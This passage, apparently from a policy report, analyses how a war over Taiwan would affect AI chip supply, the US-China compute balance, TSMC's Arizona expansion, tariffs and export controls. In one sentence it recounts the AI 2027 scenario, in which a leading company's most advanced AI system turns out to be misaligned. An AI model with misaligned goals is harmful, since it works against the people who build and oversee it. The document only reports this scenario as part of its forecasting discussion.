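Both effects are possible, at different times. While the American plants still rely on Taiwan for packaging and research, more investment in them gives Washington more reason to care about the island. That reason weakens once the plants can operate without Taiwan's help. Goldstein's warning is therefore more relevant to the next few years, and Pham and Scholten's to the period after that. Goldstein's argument is also about what the United States should do, and China could still be deterred by what the United States might do.

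Hsiao draws a more hopeful conclusion from American dependence. She finds that the AI race has raised Taiwan's importance much more for Washington than for Beijing, which wanted unification long before modern AI. She recommends that the United States use its dependence to make a business case for stability in the Taiwan Strait, both at home and with Beijing. American companies that need Taiwan's chips should be easy to persuade. Chinese AI developers are harder to persuade because export controls have already taken away much of what they would lose in a war.

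## What a war over Taiwan would do to the supply of computing power

A war over Taiwan would leave everyone with fewer new chips, and it would also change how far the United States is ahead of China in AI. A long war might set AI back by years everywhere without changing which country leads. Even a short crisis that destroyed nothing might shift the balance between them considerably.

### How long the chips would be missing

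Published estimates of the recovery time run from months to fifteen years, largely because they assume different kinds of damage. At the short end, a Bloomberg Economics report carried by Insurance Journal (2026) considers a blockade that leaves the fabs standing but idle, perhaps because they cannot import what they need. Exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. Some of that delay is unavoidable because an empty production line needs months to finish its first leading-edge wafers. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip inventories to run out within weeks.

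An invasion would probably do more lasting harm. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial areas, so even accurate strikes could damage fabs. Cyberattacks could cut off their power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under siege.

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites two longer estimates, one of which is that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. That is plausible for matching TSMC's technology but too short for replacing its production volume. Samsung, the second-largest foundry, has less than a tenth of TSMC's foundry revenue, and even TSMC needs about a year and a half to add a single fab in Taiwan.

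The other estimate, from 2022, is that world microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years". It assumes that war or an embargo destroys Taiwan's entire chip industry, that replacing it costs trillions of dollars, and that engineers elsewhere have to relearn what TSMC's staff know. Even these assumptions don't quite imply so large a fall. By Bloomberg's count, losing Taiwan would remove 62 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31 per cent of less advanced ones, leaving far more than the world made in the early 2000s. Output could fall that low only if fabs in other countries also stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials and couldn't find substitutes for years. A commenter on the LessWrong post adds that the estimate is old, and that the United States has since gained a working TSMC fab in Arizona and begun to deal with its dependence on foreign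 rare earths.

If the fabs were destroyed but most of the engineers escaped, recovery seems more likely to take several years than either 20 months or fifteen years. New buildings would take two or three years, and ASML would have to replace lithography machines that were already in short supply. The larger uncertainty is how many engineers would survive and get out, and how well they would work in factories they had not built.

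### The damage to the world economy

A war between the United States and China over Taiwan would cost $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6 per cent of world output, according to a Bloomberg report in Insurance Journal. Bloomberg's January 2024 estimate, reported by Taiwan News, was $10 trillion. The newer estimate breaks down as follows.

| Economy | Loss of GDP in a war | Loss of GDP in a blockade |
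|---|---|---|
| World | 9.6% | 5.3% |
| Taiwan | 40% (an assumption) | 12.5% |
| South Korea | 23% | – |
| Japan | 14.7% | – |
| China | 11% | 8.9% |
| European Union | 10.9% | – |
| United States | 6.6% | 3.2% |

The model adds up damage from lost chips, lost trade and a financial shock. For chips, it assumes that a factory stops if it lacks one essential part, so output in chip-using industries falls by the same percentage as chip supply. In the modelled war, production of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75 per cent and production in other chip-using industries by 65 per cent. Trade between the United States and China ends, and America's allies put 50 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods. The financial shock is about the size of the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

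Some of these assumptions probably make the total too high. Bloomberg's economists model a full year of war, though they think a war of a few months is more plausible, and companies with stockpiles could keep operating for longer than modelled. Other assumptions make it too low. The model leaves out China's likely ban on exports of critical minerals, and AI now supports so much of the American stock market that a crash could be worse than the one in the model. If every industry that depends on chips stopped altogether, the loss would exceed 15 per cent of world output.

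Even without any fighting, the blockade would cost about $5.9 trillion, mainly through lost chips. That is nearly three times the $2 trillion that Michèle Flournoy gave as the cost of destroying TSMC. The gap shows how much the cost depends on whether factories can work around a missing part. The war in Iran offers a rough comparison. When it closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, the International Monetary Fund warned of a possible global recession, and Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) judged that a crisis over Taiwan would be far worse.

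China loses a larger share of its economy than the United States in both of Bloomberg's cases, because it depends more on trade with the countries that would turn against it. Its chip shortage would be less severe, however, because it would stop exporting its own older chips and keep them for its factories. Chinese manufacturers would face a shortfall of 30 per cent, while advanced electronics elsewhere would lose 75 per cent. A war would be a disaster for China's prosperity, but a Chinese government that cared mainly about the AI race might still see some advantage in it.

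### Who would end up ahead

An invented example shows how absolute and relative losses can differ. Suppose the United States has 100 units of computing power and adds 100 a year, 90 of them from Taiwan. China has 15 and adds 10 a year, 3 of them from Taiwan. No chips wear out, and neither country's own production grows. The table shows how much computing power each country would have after two years of peace and after two years of each of four kinds of crisis.

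| After two years | United States | China | Ratio | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 300 | 35 | 8.6 to 1 | 335 |
| Taiwan's output stops | 120 | 29 | 4.1 to 1 | 149 |
| Taiwan's and China's output stops | 120 | 15 | 8.0 to 1 | 135 |
| All output stops | 100 | 15 | 6.7 to 1 | 115 |
| A settlement gives China 30 of Taiwan's 93 units a year | 246 | 89 | 2.8 to 1 | 335 |

Without Taiwan, the United States would have 60 per cent less computing power and China only 17 per cent less. The American lead would halve but would still be more than four to one. If the fighting spread to Chinese fabs, the American lead would be almost as large as in peacetime, although the world would have less than half the computing power. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* considers this possible, since the United States might bomb Chinese fabs if TSMC's were bombed, and China might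 disable American fabs with cyberattacks. If nobody were making chips, the country with the larger stock would benefit.

The settlement in the last row would benefit China the most and destroy nothing. The LessWrong post describes how it might come about. China could blockade Taiwan or seize some outlying islands, and the United States might loosen its export controls, or even let China have TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for an end to the crisis. An American government that expected little from AI might consider this a small concession.

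Real figures for installed chips are rough. Pham and Scholten put the United States' share at 74 per cent and China's at 15, which would make the starting ratio 4.9 to 1 instead of 6.7 to 1. If American deliveries shrink in the same proportion, losing Taiwan for two years would leave the ratio at about 3.1 to 1.

The share that comes from Taiwan matters more. If it were Bloomberg's 62 per cent instead of 90, the United States would have 176 units after two years without Taiwan, and the ratio would be 6.1 to 1. But Bloomberg's figure covers 2024 capacity for all advanced logic chips, including those in phones. AI processors and the packaging they need depend more heavily on Taiwan, so the example's 90 per cent is probably closer to the truth.

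War could also stop chipmaking in South Korea. Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor analyst theorizes that China wants to destroy TSMC* reports one analyst's view that an invasion would disrupt supply chains enough to leave South Korean chipmakers unable to compete too. Losing South Korea's output would remove most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Micron's share might be enough for the few processors that American fabs could still make, if its plants in Asia kept working.

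Over a longer period, the outcome depends on how fast each country's own chipmaking grows. Suppose Taiwan's output never returns and China doubles its domestic production every year, from 7 units to 14, 28, 56 and 112, while American production stays at 10. China passes the United States in the fifth year, with a total stock of 232 units against 150. If American production also doubles every year, the United States has 410 by then and stays ahead. A 20-month interruption would therefore be unlikely to change who leads, but one of ten or fifteen years could, especially as the large American stock of chips wore out.

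### Whether a war might come before governments take AGI seriously

In most AI forecasts that include a conflict over Taiwan, the conflict is about AI. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that war could easily come for older reasons, before either government takes AGI seriously. As evidence that China is preparing, it cites specialised landing barges and exercises in which civilian car ferries carry troops. China's leaders may also believe that slower growth and an ageing population will weaken the country later.

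The post, written when Xi was 72 (between June 2025 and June 2026), cites forecasts from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Manifold gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance of one before 2030, probably not counting blockades. The post's author thought 22 per cent might be a bit high and had bet accordingly.

Later odds are lower. In late July 2026 traders on Polymarket, which uses real money, put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2027 at 13 per cent, according to Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*. Trading was light, at about $16,000 in a day. Much of the fall from 22 per cent may reflect only the passing of time. If the earlier figure came from the start of 2026, two years before the deadline, and the monthly risk stayed the same, then by late July the remaining chance would have been

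1 − 0.78^(17/24) ≈ 16 per cent

So only about three of the nine percentage points would be a real change of opinion, and some of those may come from comparing two different markets.

American officials also thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters report that The Straits Times published in October as *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Xi's anti-corruption campaign has removed so many commanders that a military commission that once had seven members now has only two active ones, including Xi. Beijing also wants to see whether Taiwan's 2028 election produces a friendlier government. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty" if Taiwan re-elects President Lai Ching-te. In March, Hobepappel (2026) had already argued in *Taiwan Strait Threat Assessment* that war was unlikely in 2028 as well, and perhaps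 in 2029.

A delay in the military danger weakens the LessWrong argument, because governments have more time to notice AI first. A simple model makes the point. If war has a constant chance *w* of starting each year, and governments have a constant chance *a* of coming to take AGI seriously, then

chance that war comes first ≈ w / (w + a)

Polymarket's price implies that the annual chance of war, *w*, is about 10 per cent. If governments have an even chance of changing their minds within eight years, the annual chance that they do so, *a*, is about 9 per cent, and war comes first slightly more than half the time. If they have an even chance of doing so within three years, *a* is about 23 per cent and war comes first about 30 per cent of the time. Counting blockades as well as war would make conflict more likely to come first in both cases.

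Three years now looks like a better estimate than eight. The post relied partly on a forecasting model. Under one forecaster's median settings, AI automated coding in 2031 and reached superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's) in 2034. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, objected in the comments that this was a misleading summary of what they expected, and the post now attributes such late dates to only some of them. AI has advanced quickly since. Governments can also take AGI seriously years before it exists, and by May 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed that AI safety measures were important. A crisis could still begin over an election or a collision at sea, as the post argues, but the governments involved would now probably have thought about AI at least a little.

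### Taiwan in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, a detailed fictional forecast that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, follows a leading American company, OpenBrain, and a Chinese one, DeepCent, as AI systems take over AI research. Taiwan has a small part in it. In the LessWrong post's summary, China's leaders consider an invasion or a blockade, but only in response to the American advantage in computing power. In another scenario the post mentions, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 after American cyberattacks on Chinese AI. According to the post, forecasters may reasonably leave out a war with other causes, but they should say so and estimate how likely it is.

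*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a forum post with a short computer simulation, adds such a war to the story. (An aligned ASI is an artificial superintelligence that pursues the goals its makers intended.) In May 2025 OpenBrain has about nine times DeepCent's computing power. OpenBrain's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 a year and DeepCent's by a factor of 5. The invasion cuts the supply of new chips to American companies to about an eighteenth of its previous level. In response, the American government gives OpenBrain its rivals' chips, which multiplies OpenBrain's computing power by 2.5. China merges its own developers in May 2026, which also multiplies DeepCent's computing power by 2.5.

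The simulation tries two rules for turning computing power, C, into research progress:

monthly progress ∝ √C, or monthly progress ∝ C

The square-root rule suits a time when human researchers still do most of the thinking, so quadrupling the chips only doubles the speed of research. The second rule suits a time when AI systems do the research, so doubling the chips doubles the number of researchers. Under the square-root rule, OpenBrain stays ahead unless China steals one of its models. If China steals one in January 2027, the American lead shrinks to three months if the invasion happened in March 2026, or to eight months if it happened in November 2026. Under the second rule, DeepCent catches up with OpenBrain's total computation in 2028 in either case.

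The earlier invasion date passed without a war, and the starting figures come from the scenario, so the results have little value as predictions. The simulation also favours China. Under the post's assumptions, an invasion would force both countries to rely on domestic chips, but the code cuts only OpenBrain's deliveries and keeps DeepCent's growing fivefold every year. The simulation is more useful for showing how the American lead would depend on the way AI research is done. With a ratio of 4.1 to 1, as in the invented example, the United States would do research about twice as fast as China under the first rule and about four times as fast under the second.

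### More time for safety work, or less

If advanced AI is dangerous and nobody yet knows how to make it safe, a delay could be valuable, even one caused by a terrible war. *AI 2027* attributes about half of past AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. On that assumption, a 20-month halt in the growth of computing power would set progress back by about ten months. The true delay might be longer, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. According to the LessWrong post, a war would almost certainly slow AI down, and the United States and China could delay AGI significantly if they sabotaged each other's AI projects badly enough.

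The same post explains why the extra time might be of little use. If leaders already at war came to see AGI as decisive, they would treat it as a weapon. The likely results, according to the post, are attacks on fabs and data centres, secret national projects and even assassinations, with little room for safety research or agreements between the two countries. Safety researchers would also have to compete with the armed forces for scarce chips, and outsiders could no longer examine the most capable models.

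A smaller American lead could be dangerous. In one of *AI 2027*'s two endings, OpenBrain's most advanced system turns out to be misaligned. The United States pools its companies' computing power and slows down to build a safer system, which its lead gives it time to do. A lead of three months would leave little time for this. One commenter on the LessWrong post fears that a war would leave the United States and China with roughly equal computing power, so that neither dared to slow down. This argument is weaker if a war also cuts China's production, since the American lead might then survive. It also assumes that a country with a comfortable lead would use it to make AI safer, which is far from certain.

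The timing of a war probably matters more than its length. If a war began while AI progress still depended mostly on human researchers, and ended within months, its main effect on AI might be a delay. If it began when AI systems were doing most of the research, the chips already installed would be enough to keep that research going, so losing new ones would delay it less. Governments would also have more reason to seize those chips and work in secret. These practices could outlast the shortage, because a country can rebuild its fabs in a few years and still distrust its former enemy.

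## TSMC's factories in Arizona

Making some of Taiwan's chips elsewhere is an obvious precaution against a war that could cut off the supply. The largest attempt so far is TSMC's campus in Phoenix, Arizona, which was first planned as one fab and is now planned as twelve plants. Only one of them makes chips today, and its AI processors still have to be flown to Taiwan before anyone can use them.

### From $12 billion to $265 billion

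In 2020 TSMC planned to spend $12 billion on a single fab in Arizona. By April 2024 the plan had grown to three fabs for $65 billion. TSMC added $100 billion in March 2025 and another $100 billion in July 2026, which brought the total to $265 billion, according to NIST, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The money will pay for ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre, according to the Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026). The total is more than TSMC would invest worldwide in four years at its current rate.

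Politicians have an interest in announcing larger investment figures. When TSMC broke ground on its fifth Phoenix fab on 4 December 2026, President Trump said the company's total investment in Arizona had reached $365 billion. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had twice given the total as $265 billion before Trump corrected him, as 黃 (2026) reports in *川普喊3650億 台積電：仍2650億*. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, joked that he had to add another $100 billion every time he met the president. The company later told Reuters that its investment "remains US$265 billion", but a White House official repeated the higher figure, according to Coglianese (2026) in *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory*. Working production lines are better evidence of what the project has achieved than either figure.

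### What Phoenix makes today

The first fab has been making chips in volume since late 2024 on N4, a 4 nm-class process, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). The fab makes wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors and will supply Apple with more than 100 million chips in 2026 for products including iPhones, iPads and watches.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) mentions reports of high yields (the share of chips that work) but gives no figure. In July, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that the fab was contributing to TSMC's profits. This is some indirect evidence of high yields, because making a profit would be difficult if a large part of the fab's wafers were ruined, even at current high chip prices.

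TSMC says only that it plans for the campus to make "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. Apple's order of 100 million chips a year gives a rough idea of the first fab's current output. If those chips average one square centimetre, a wafer yields about 600 good ones, so the order would take about 167,000 wafers a year, or 14,000 a month. This estimate excludes wafers for Nvidia and other customers.

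TSMC cannot yet finish an AI processor in Phoenix. When its fab there produced its first chips for Nvidia's GB300 in July 2026, TSMC flew them to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem (2026) reports in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*. If a war stopped Taiwan's packaging plants, the Phoenix fab could keep making these chips, but few would become usable AI processors unless another company could package them. TSMC has begun work on a packaging plant in Phoenix and wants CoWoS packaging running there before 2029, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

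| Plant | Process | State of work in late 2026 | Target for volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fab | N4 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Second fab | N3 | Building complete, equipment due from the fourth quarter | Second half of 2027 |
| Third fab | N2 and A16 | Under construction, equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | – | Early construction | – |
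| Fifth fab | – | Groundbreaking on 4 December | – |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction | Before 2029 |

A fab's building is finished well before the fab can supply chips. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and expects to need about two more years to install the equipment and get the production line working reliably. Customers must also test their own designs on the line.

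### Grants, tariffs and the January 2026 agreement

The 2022 CHIPS Act, which provided the $52.7 billion in federal chip funding, gave TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants, about a tenth of the $65 billion plan they supported. The law also created a tax credit, which may be worth much more. In 2025 Congress raised the credit from 25 to 35 per cent of a company's investment in a chip factory, for factories whose construction starts by the end of 2026. The credit on a $20 billion fab would be $7 billion, which gave TSMC a good reason to break ground on the fifth fab before the deadline.

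The Trump administration kept the grants and also threatened tariffs. In January 2026 Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on a narrow class of advanced chips (*Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products*, Federal Register, 2026). The duty does not apply to chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, public bodies and most consumer and industrial uses. In the first half of the year, $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the country almost untaxed (*Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, Hsiao, 2026).

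The proclamation also sets out a second phase, with broader tariffs at a "significant" rate and relief for companies that invest in American production. Lutnick said in September that such a tariff was coming and that companies committed to American manufacturing would be exempt (Law360, *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). The data-centre exemption could also end. Trump ordered a review of that market by 1 July, but the government had not published one by late August (Stan 2026, *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*).

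Taiwan negotiated its share of that relief in advance, in a memorandum that the two governments' unofficial representatives signed on 15 January 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* gives these main terms:

- Taiwanese companies will invest at least $250 billion in American chip, energy and AI production.
- Taiwan will provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees to support further investment.
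- The general "reciprocal" tariff on Taiwanese goods will be no more than 15 per cent.
- A company building a chip factory in the United States may import up to 2.5 times its planned capacity free of the chip tariff during construction, and will pay a reduced rate on anything above that.
- Once the factory is complete, the company may import 1.5 times its new American capacity free of the chip tariff.

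Suppose a company builds a factory that can make 100 units a year. It can import 250 units duty-free during construction. Afterwards it makes 100 in the United States and can import 150 duty-free. American customers receive 250 units in both periods, but 40 per cent are now made in the United States. The administration's target for domestic production is also 40 per cent, so it may have chosen the multiples of 2.5 and 1.5 to match.

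The Commerce Department describes the $250 billion as new investment, but Lutnick said it included the $100 billion TSMC had pledged in 2025, according to *TSMC's Arizona Plants Make Cutting-Edge Chips for Apple, Nvidia*. A wider trade agreement followed in February. Taiwan's legislature must review it, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. By July, planned tariff changes for American cars had stalled in the legislature, Shu (2026) reports in *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains*.

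It is hard to say how much any of these measures influenced TSMC. It chose Phoenix two years before the CHIPS Act, and it made its largest pledges while facing the threat of tariffs and more orders from AI companies than it could supply. That demand would have required new fabs somewhere, so the grants, tax credit and tariff threats probably affected where TSMC built them more than whether it built them.

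### What Washington, Taipei and TSMC want

The US government wants protection against losing access to Taiwan's chips. The January proclamation estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips but fully makes only about 10 per cent of those it needs, and warns that an interruption in supply could strain industry and the armed forces. Yet the tariff exempts the data-centre chips that American AI depends on. For now the administration seems to care more about building data centres quickly than about where their chips come from.

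The 40 per cent target has been described in two ways. The Stimson Center describes it as meeting 40 per cent of American demand for advanced chips from domestic production by the end of Trump's term, in January 2029. Arbiterz's *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Pact Unlocks $250 Billion Investment to Expand American Chip Manufacturing* describes it as moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States. For chips in general, these targets are very different, because 40 per cent of American consumption is only about a tenth of world consumption. They are closer for AI chips, because the United States has roughly three quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power, so 40 per cent of its demand would be about 30 per cent of what Taiwan makes.

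Taiwan rejected the second version in February 2026, calling a 40 per cent shift of its capacity "impossible". The objection has practical grounds, because Taiwan's chip industry relies on companies that are close together. The Stimson Center counts more than 300 of them, covering every step from design to testing, and attributes much of the industry's efficiency to this closeness. A fab can open abroad without most of these companies, but it then has to ship materials and half-finished chips back and forth.

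Taiwan's government also has a political reason to refuse, because it wants the island to remain indispensable. In 2025 it was preparing tighter controls on exports of advanced process technology and on chip companies' investments abroad, according to Electronics360's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025). TSMC's schedule already keeps Phoenix two generations behind Taiwan. The campus makes 4 nm chips, while TSMC's newest lines in Taiwan make 2 nm chips. In 2028 Phoenix should be making 3 nm chips, but TSMC plans to start volume production that year on A14, the generation after 2 nm. The gap could narrow to one generation if the third fab opens on time.

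In November 2026, *Foreign Affairs* published "America's AI Ambitions Depend on Taiwan", an article by Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung (summarised in Voice of America, 2026). Lin borrows the Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's comparison of the AI industry to a cake with five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. He argues that the United States must hold or build an advantage in every layer to beat China, and that it needs Taiwan to do so. He also answers Trump's repeated charge that Taiwan "stole" the American chip industry, arguing that Taiwanese manufacturing lowered American companies' costs and let them concentrate on design and research.

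Lin is right about the present, but an American official could also take his argument as a reason to spend more on replacing Taiwan. In its reply, the State Department called Taiwan a global leader in advanced manufacturing and welcomed TSMC's additional $100 billion for factories in the United States. Lin's better argument is that a country duplicating Taiwan's industry would pay more for chips and wait longer for them.

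TSMC wants to keep its customers and hold down its costs. Wei attributed the July expansion to "strong multi-year demand from our leading U.S. customers". The orders are real, though the explanation also flatters the customers and the government. AMD (2026), which designs processors for servers and AI, sent its chief executive to the December groundbreaking and plans to make its newest server processors on the 2 nm process in Phoenix. Manufacturing in Arizona would also protect TSMC's much larger exports from Taiwan if the broad tariff is imposed. Experienced engineers are TSMC's scarcest resource, and using them in Taiwan is still cheaper, so the company has reason to build enough in Arizona to satisfy Washington and its customers while keeping its newest processes at home.

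### How much American demand Arizona could meet

Published plans allow a rough estimate of the share of American demand for AI chips that TSMC's Phoenix factories could meet, though several of the numbers below are assumptions.

The imports of $143.2 billion in half a year come to about $286 billion a year. Suppose all of this is AI hardware and each AI processor, with its share of the surrounding server, costs $50,000. Nvidia's current processors each combine two very large chips. About 60 such chips fit on a wafer, and if 40 work, one wafer supplies 20 processors.

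$286 billion ÷ $50,000 ÷ 20 ÷ 12 ≈ 24,000 wafers a month

This estimate starts from roughly 25,000 wafers a month in 2026 and assumes that deliveries of computing power double every year, with better chips and additional wafers contributing equally. The number of wafers then grows by a factor of √2 a year, so it doubles every two years, to 50,000 a month in 2028 and 100,000 in 2030.

The modern fabs in the OECD's database average about 32,000 full-size wafers a month. To estimate supply, suppose each Phoenix fab can make 25,000. Suppose the first is at full capacity in 2028 while the second, still increasing production, averages 15,000, and the first three are at full capacity in 2030. Suppose also that AI processors get a third of the output, because Apple's order alone would take more than half of the first fab's capacity and AMD wants capacity for its server chips.

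2028: (25,000 + 15,000) ÷ 3 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 27 per cent

2030: (3 × 25,000) ÷ 3 ÷ 100,000 = 25 per cent

Phoenix nearly doubles its output between these years and still falls slightly behind demand. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change in assumptions | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 25% |
| AI processors get half of Phoenix's output | 40% | 38% |
| American demand is twice as large | 13% | 13% |
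| The first fab's process is too old for new AI processors | 10% | 17% |
| A fourth fab is full by 2030 | 27% | 33% |

A reasonable central guess for the share is about a quarter in both years. It would reach 40 per cent by January 2029 only in the most favourable of these cases. For most of 2028, Phoenix may be able to make almost no working processors without Taiwan, because its packaging plant may not have opened. Even after the plant opens, most of the high-bandwidth memory would come from South Korean companies.

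### New fabs in other places

TSMC has also filed plans for a $22.6 billion campus in Brazos County, Texas, but the campus would not make 2 nm-class chips until 2031 (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*). TSMC's first Japanese fab opened in Kumamoto in 2024 with much older processes, mainly to make chips for cars and image sensors, so it protects Japanese manufacturers from a shortage but does little for AI.

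Samsung and Intel would be more useful if TSMC's headquarters and research were cut off, because neither depends on TSMC's engineers to develop its processes. In July 2025 Samsung won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's next AI chips at a new fab in Taylor, Texas. Intel makes chips with its most advanced process in Chandler, near Phoenix, and in 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the company. But a customer that switches manufacturers must adapt its design to the new process and test it again, which usually takes more than a year.

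### Whether dispersal makes war less likely

Moving production out of Taiwan weakens both China's motive to halt production there and America's motive to defend the island. If the Phoenix factories meet only about a quarter of American demand for AI chips in 2030, neither effect can be very large by then. An attack would still remove most of the supply of new AI chips, and Washington would still have good reason to prevent one.

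A Chinese government considering a preventive war to slow American AI would have reason to watch the packaging plant in Phoenix more closely than the fabs there, because the plant's opening would be the first step that allowed the United States to keep making AI processors in substantial numbers after the loss of Taiwan.

The Stimson Center finds that Washington's forceful campaign to bring chipmaking to the United States has already reduced Taiwanese people's trust in America. If China's leaders also take that campaign as a sign that America is preparing to do without Taiwan, deterrence could weaken years before the new plants provide much protection. The Stimson Center nevertheless thinks that closer ties between American and Taiwanese companies could strengthen the silicon shield, which is plausible as long as the Phoenix factories depend on Taiwan.

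If the United States would defend Taiwan mainly because of its alliances and to keep China from dominating the western Pacific, moving some chip production to Arizona reduces Taiwan's protection only a little and leaves everyone better prepared for a war. If it would fight mainly for the chips, Taiwan is right to be slow to move production abroad. In either case, the administration could reduce the danger by continuing to arm Taiwan and by presenting the Arizona plants as additional capacity, whereas demanding 40 per cent of Taiwan's industry increases it.

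## Export controls on lithography machines and minerals

A fab in Phoenix still needs lithography machines from the Netherlands, and its motors and power supplies contain metals that China refines. Governments control exports of both. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan limit the chips and chipmaking machines that China can buy. China limits sales of gallium, germanium and rare earths, a group of 17 metals used mainly in strong magnets. Each side has answered the other's restrictions with new ones. Since November 2025, each has suspended some of its own on the understanding that the other does the same.

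### The exchange since 2019

| Date | United States and its allies | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The Netherlands declines to renew ASML's licence to ship an EUV machine to China | – |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | – |
| July–September 2023 | Japan and the Netherlands require licences for more chipmaking machines | Requires licences for gallium and germanium |
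| December 2024 | The United States adds high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | Bans gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States |
| April 2025 | The United States announces tariffs on most of the world | Requires licences for seven rare earths |
| September–October 2025 | The United States extends its blacklist to subsidiaries | Broadens its rare-earth controls |
| November 2025 | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | Suspends the December 2024 ban and the October 2025 controls for a year |
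| January 2026 | Allows case-by-case sales of Nvidia's H200 | Later restricts H200 imports |
| November 2026 | Restricts foundry work and remote computing for Chinese companies, but extends its suspension | Extends its suspensions |

American controls bind companies in other countries through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American law to a chip made abroad if American technology went into making it, and every leading-edge fab uses American tools or software. TSMC therefore needs the US government's permission for some sales from Taiwan to China. China adopted the same idea in October 2025, when new rules required a Chinese licence for some foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value.

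China's mineral ban, Announcement No. 46 of 2024, came a day after the Biden administration's December controls. Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) summarises its second clause, under which exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States are "not to be permitted in principle" and buyers of graphite face stricter checks. China has suspended only this clause. The first clause, which bans sales of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military, remains in force, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

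The suspensions came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. The main American concession on export controls was to suspend the Affiliates Rule, which extends restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries they own at least half of. That suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The wider trade truce expires on the same day, and China's suspension of its mineral ban runs until 27 January.

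China announced that last extension on 24 November 2026, a week after another Trump–Xi summit and five days after a tough new American chip rule took effect. A Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times called it a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility", but it lasts only two months. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), noted that it ends at about the same time as the tariff deal and leaves China's general licensing system in place. China can bring the ban back within weeks if the truce fails. The day after the announcement, Washington set out plans for new tariffs, including 20 per cent on China.

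### What the November 2026 rule changed

American rules require foundries to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre processor unless there is evidence otherwise. Until November 2026, Chinese designers had ways to rebut this presumption. TSMC could check a design's computing power itself, and some customers had an independent packaging or testing company confirm that a chip fell outside the controls. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closes most of these routes to designers headquartered in China.

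TSMC responded by halting affected Chinese orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer has an American licence, according to *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Affected designers can generally still order 28 nm and 40 nm chips, but not with high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging. One source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7 nm process until the rule took effect, though Reuters could not verify how they had done so. Samsung also paused deliveries to customers including ByteDance and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlun, according to a Financial Times report cited in 박's *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (2026), but the number of chips involved is unconfirmed. The rule also covers smartphone chips. Washington will probably license those, but the wait could disrupt production.

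The rule's other main target is computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. An exporter now needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre in any country if it knows the data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's total processing performance is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800.

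12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

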